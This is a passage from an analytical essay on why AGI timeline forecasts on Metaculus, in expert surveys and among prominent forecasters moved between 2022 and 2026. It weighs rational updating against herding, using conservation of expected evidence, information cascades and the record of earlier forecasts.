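| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| After 10 November 2026 | | April 2030 |

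In July 2023, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in about two and a half years. They still expected it in about two years in late 2024 (December 2026) and in mid-2026 (June 2028). This looks like the pattern Alexander noticed in the surveys, but there is another explanation. The question requires one system to pass every test on a list, and somebody has to run the tests. In 2022, one of the site's top forecasters told fellow users that he was less worried about whether an AI could pass them all within a decade than about whether any single AI would be put through them. A forecaster with that worry could think AI was improving quickly and still move the date back each year.

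The AGI median moved later by three years between early 2025 and February 2026, when Longterm Wiki saved a copy of the page. In the second half of 2026 it moved earlier again, to November 2030, with half of the combined probability on Metaculus between March 2028 and October 2036. The latest median, from a copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* made after 10 November 2026, is 15 April 2030. That is almost exactly the same date as in early 2025, but it is now three and a half years away instead of five. Some of the movement may have come from new forecasters, since the number on the question grew from about 1,400 in late 2024 to 1,900.

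*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports a more dramatic change, with the average Metaculus forecast for AGI falling over four years from 50 years away to five. This average is a mean, which a few forecasts of very late dates can raise considerably, so it can fall further than the median. 80,000 Hours also warns that the forecast's definition of AGI has problems.

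Metaculus forecasters seem to have shortened their timelines before the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts did. The Metaculus date for weakly general AI moved earlier almost immediately after Google published PaLM in April 2022. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed that summer still put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2060, and their date changed only in the next survey. People who follow forecasting questions closely had apparently recognized the progress before ChatGPT made it obvious to others, including many people who worked in AI.

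Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, also shortened her timeline before ChatGPT. In 2020 she estimated when someone could afford the computing power to train an AI as capable as a human brain, with a median of 2052. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040. Alexander reports that she was partly reacting to how impressive the GPT models were, but had also corrected an overestimate of the cost of computing and lowered her bar for what counted.

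### Samotsvety and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Samotsvety, a small group of experienced forecasters, published an updated AGI forecast in January 2023, after ChatGPT but before GPT-4. Grace and colleagues give its median as 2043, close to the 2039 they report for Metaculus's AGI question that year and the 2047 that AI researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that autumn. The three groups answered different questions, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, the forecasts suggest that in early 2023 serious forecasters did not yet expect AGI within a decade.

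The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament closed its forecasts in October 2022, so it provides a record of opinion just before ChatGPT. It brought together 88 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record on short-term questions) and specialists in AI and other risks, and had them try to change each other's minds. By the end, the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI specialists' was 3%. These estimates of danger cannot be turned into dates, but they show that people with different backgrounds could remain far apart after looking at the same technology and hearing each other's arguments.

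The organisation behind the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, now runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. In its survey of April and May 2026, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person would cost. The Metaculus median at about the same time was February 2033, 17 years earlier, a gap larger than the whole shift in AI researchers' forecasts between 2022 and 2023. The institute's demanding definition explains some of the difference. Caution may also contribute, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had been among the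 slowest to anticipate the previous 18 months of progress.

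## Was the shift a rational update or herding?

Some people shortened their timelines in 2022 and 2023 because the new models were better than they had expected. Others did so because Hinton, Bengio or the forecasters on Metaculus now expected AGI sooner. Many probably had both reasons. Changing a forecast because others changed theirs is sensible as far as their changes are evidence about AI, but going further than that is herding. The published figures do not separate these motives, so one has to infer them from how the forecasts moved and how the old ones turned out.

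### The rule for changing one's mind

A forecaster's beliefs can change only in certain ways if they are to stay consistent. Let H be a claim such as "AGI will arrive by 2040", and let E be something she might observe, such as the next model being far better than the last. Then:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Here P(H | E) is the probability she will give H if she observes E. Her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence. If she expects, on average, to be more confident next year, she should be more confident now.

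In May 2023, Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to people's reactions to GPT-4. Many people who had not worried about AI causing a catastrophe become much more worried after trying a new model. He thought this reasonable for anyone who had not expected AI to improve so much so soon. But he argued that someone who already expects GPT-5 to be much better, and expects to be alarmed by it, has no reason to wait for its release before becoming more worried.

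In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her figure today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If she says 10% because GPT-6 still feels remote, she is making a mistake that she could correct now. Carlsmith had made the same mistake. He had once put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. These figures implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% when he met such a system, but he expected to be much more worried than that.

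His essay is about danger, but the rule also applies to dates. It allows a forecaster to predict which way she will move. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election should expect tomorrow's newspaper to make her slightly surer, because that likely small rise balances the 1% chance that her confidence will fall to zero. But the chance that a probability will one day be x times as high can be at most 1 in x. Suppose that before ChatGPT Bengio had given human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. He should then have thought it at most 22% likely that he would ever reach the 90% he gave in August 2023. A consistent forecaster can make such a jump only after seeing something she had thought unlikely.

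### Why a falling median proves little

Conservation of expected evidence applies to probabilities and to the mean of a forecast, but not to the median, which most reports give. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 45% chance of arriving in 2035 and a 55% chance of arriving in 2065. She expects some evidence soon, and thinks there is an 80% chance it will favour the early date.

| | Chance of this evidence | AGI in 2035 | AGI in 2065 | Median date | Mean date |
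|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | | 45% | 55% | 2065 | 2051.5 |
| If the evidence favours 2035 | 80% | 55% | 45% | 2035 | 2048.5 |
| If the evidence favours 2065 | 20% | 5% | 95% | 2065 | 2063.5 |

Her probability for 2035 is consistent with the rule, since 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 5% is 45%. Yet she knows in advance that her median has an 80% chance of falling by 30 years. If it does, her probability for 2035 will have risen by only ten percentage points and her mean date will have moved by three years. A large fall in a median therefore proves neither that the forecaster made an error nor that she learned much.

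In March 2023, a reader commenting on the forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* fitted a straight line to the history of the Metaculus AGI forecast. The predicted date had been moving 5.5 years earlier each year. If that trend continued, forecasters on 9 October 2025 would expect AGI that same day. A second line, fitted only to forecasts made since the start of 2022, showed the date moving 16 years earlier each year, which would bring that day forward to 31 October 2023.

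Another reader disputed that there was a trend at all, arguing that the forecast date had drifted later until early 2022, when forecasters made one steep revision, and had been roughly flat since. The points were noisy enough to fit any of these interpretations. Both crossing dates have now passed, and the Metaculus median in November 2026 was still more than three years away. The single step described the data better than either line, although it gave no basis for predicting that the median would fall by several more years by late 2024.

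The lines appealed to people who believed that a forecaster who sees her view drifting should "just update all the way" to where it is heading. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* argues that a steady drift can be consistent. Suppose a forecaster thinks that either AI will cause a catastrophe or somebody will first find a way to make it safe. Each year without a solution slightly raises her probability of catastrophe, and a solution would lower it sharply. Her estimate can keep rising without being inconsistent because the small chance of a large drop balances the likely small increases.

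Timelines can work the same way. One commenter recalled starting with a 30% chance that language models would stop improving as they grew. Models kept improving with GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the commenter's median eventually moved from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035. Moving to 2030–2035 at the start would have meant ignoring a real chance that progress would stall. According to the post, though, a forecaster should update all at once if she has been relying on one specific obstacle and that obstacle disappears. Bengio was in roughly that position when GPT-4 turned out to be better at deliberate reasoning.

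A second commenter pointed out that a steady drift can also come from counting the same evidence repeatedly. Someone who hears one person after another announce that they have adopted a belief, without hearing their reasons, may become more confident than the original evidence warrants, and should then partly reverse the change.

### Deference and double counting

Economists call an extreme form of herding an information cascade. People choose one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones chose but not why. At some point the earlier choices outweigh any one person's own evidence. Each person then copies them whatever she privately thinks, so the next person learns nothing from her choice.

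Suppose that AGI is equally likely to come early or late, and that each person receives a private hint that is right two times in three. If the first two people say "early", the third should say it too, even if her own hint pointed to "late", because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. A hundred people may end up agreeing, but because their agreement rests on only two hints, it justifies 80% confidence rather than the near certainty that a hundred independent judgements would justify.

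Forecasters usually give dates and probabilities, sometimes with reasons, and they can change them later, so a pure cascade is less likely than double counting. Sam Clarke worried about double counting in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*. He suspected that few people who state a timeline have worked one out for themselves, and that "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people". People who hear a date from many acquaintances would then be too sure of it, and groups of friends could settle on similar dates for no good reason. He asked people to say whose view they had adopted when they give a timeline.

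In October 2022, Clarke and a colleague asked users of two online forums, the EA Forum and LessWrong, whose views on timelines they relied on most, and 91 people answered. The most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all well-known writers on AI risk, came next. When Cotra moved her median from 2052 to 2040 that year, anyone relying on her had reason to move theirs too. If a dozen people had done so, they would have appeared to hold a dozen independent opinions, although all were based on hers.

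The respondents chose to take part, so they may not have been typical even of those forums. They also finished before ChatGPT came out, so their answers cannot show how much of the later shift was copying. And people may not know how much they defer to others. One respondent later said they had probably been too eager to claim a view of their own, when they had partly picked it up from the people around them. Similarly, the commenter whose median moved from 2050 first credited the move to independent thinking, then admitted that most of it came from joining a reading group.

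On Metaculus, new forecasters could have shifted the forecast much as copying would. When the date for weakly general AI moved six years earlier in April 2022, to 2036, the number of forecasters on the question had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. If all 70 newcomers gave earlier dates than everyone else, the new median would be at about the 38th percentile of the old group's dates. That could account for a good part of the six years even if no existing forecaster changed their mind. The newcomers may have studied PaLM or just read excited posts about it, and the totals don't show which.

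It makes sense to follow an expert who knows something others don't, or who can better judge the evidence everyone has seen, especially if the expert gains nothing by changing position. Carlsmith counted unexpected alarm among experts, such as signing letters and leaving jobs, as real evidence of danger. By the same reasoning, a member of the public who could not judge GPT-4 had good grounds to shorten their timeline when Hinton and Bengio did. But the two men were reacting to the same few models, so someone who had already revised their dates because of GPT-4 should have given the second and third expert much less weight than the first. They should also have considered LeCun, who rejected large language models as a route to human-level AI but got less attention for it than he would have for changing his mind.

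The same caution applies when forecasting methods agree. Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show a move towards earlier dates. Their agreement deserves some extra weight, but less than it would if they were separate sources of evidence. The people behind all three were watching the same AI systems, and forecasters on Metaculus could read the surveys. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), however, call the methods independent in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and argue that their agreement makes the move more credible.

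### Were the old forecasts too late?

Forecasters who follow each other can still move closer to the truth, so it matters whether the earlier forecasts were wrong. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI's scores on two difficult benchmarks. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, they expected scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but models reached 68%. On MATH, a set of competition problems for strong high-school students, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but models reached 50%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did.

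A consistent forecaster needs surprises like these before making a large change. But they don't show how much an AGI date should change, because a model can do well on exam questions and still lack many other abilities. Steinhardt's own forecasts improved quickly. A year later he predicted scores for July 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both close to the middle.

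Discussion did not always improve forecasts. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI specialists initially gave much higher estimates than superforecasters for the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030. The specialists lowered their estimates after talking to the superforecasters, and both groups ended at roughly $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence expected the cost to pass $1 billion by 2025. If people were deferring to one another here, it led them to expect slower progress.

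Mathematics is the clearest case of forecasts that stayed too late even after ChatGPT. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave AI even odds of proving theorems worthy of a top journal within 22 years. They put solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away. Todd reports that more than a thousand researchers surveyed in December 2024 put the second milestone at about 2054. He adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

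Forecasters closer to the event did little better. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a very hard mathematical problem by 2030. Todd had given a 7% chance of a Millennium-type solution by the end of 2027. A single early success does not prove either forecast wrong, but if they were too low, that is not the error one would expect from people carried away by enthusiasm.

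Short-term forecasts made after the shift were often accurate. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most of these forecasters were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| What they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
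| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: hacking challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters overestimated public concern and one benchmark but underestimated revenue by almost half, whereas a group that had simply got carried away would have guessed too high on every question. Being right about next year's benchmarks is poor evidence of being right about human-level AI, however, because people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

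### What would copying and learning each predict?

If people were mainly copying others, their forecast dates should have moved after famous people changed theirs, disagreement should have shrunk, and forecasts for very different abilities should have moved together. If they were mainly learning from evidence, their dates should have moved earlier or later after surprising results, and mostly for the abilities those results concerned.

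The order of events on Metaculus favours learning over herding, because forecasters there had already shortened their timelines for weakly general AI in April 2022, a year before Hinton left Google. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had seen both the models and the public alarm, so the timing of their shift is weak evidence of which one moved them. But they changed their dates for several language tasks and not for publishable theorems, which is hard to attribute to a general change of mood. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines.

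Later changes in forecasts are also hard to explain as people simply copying one another towards ever earlier dates. Among prominent forecasters who have given dated AGI forecasts at least twice, most moved earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 several moved later, including Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, while Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone in this group who changed their forecast moved earlier again. Their definitions of AGI differ, so the sizes of the moves are hard to compare, but the changes of direction cannot result from new people joining an average.

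Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, which in 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed the scenario predicted. This slower pace fits their move to later dates. Two months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

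Some of Kokotajlo's reasons were measurements. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the programming tasks they can complete, and he cut his estimate of how long this length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years of human work to one, because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Carlsmith would probably want to know whether Kokotajlo could have predicted that he would be impressed.

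The largest recent change came in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A large revision was consistent with how unlikely they had thought this result. But they work as a team and relied heavily on one report, so their forecasts are not independent of one another.

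The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel shows a smaller change among a larger group. The institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Across the group, 15% raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The question concerns AI's impact and not the date of AGI, but it shows that the panelists did not all change their answers in the same direction.

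People may also learn from evidence long after it appears. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that people were right to shorten their timelines after the METR report, although he worried that some were going too far. He wrote that many of them should have done so months earlier, and asked what they had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. The same complaint applies to 2022. Models had reached 50% on MATH by June, yet the researchers surveyed that summer had hardly changed their date for high-level machine intelligence. By the 2023 survey, so many others had shortened their timelines that a researcher who had finally examined the evidence would have given much the same date as one who was following the crowd.
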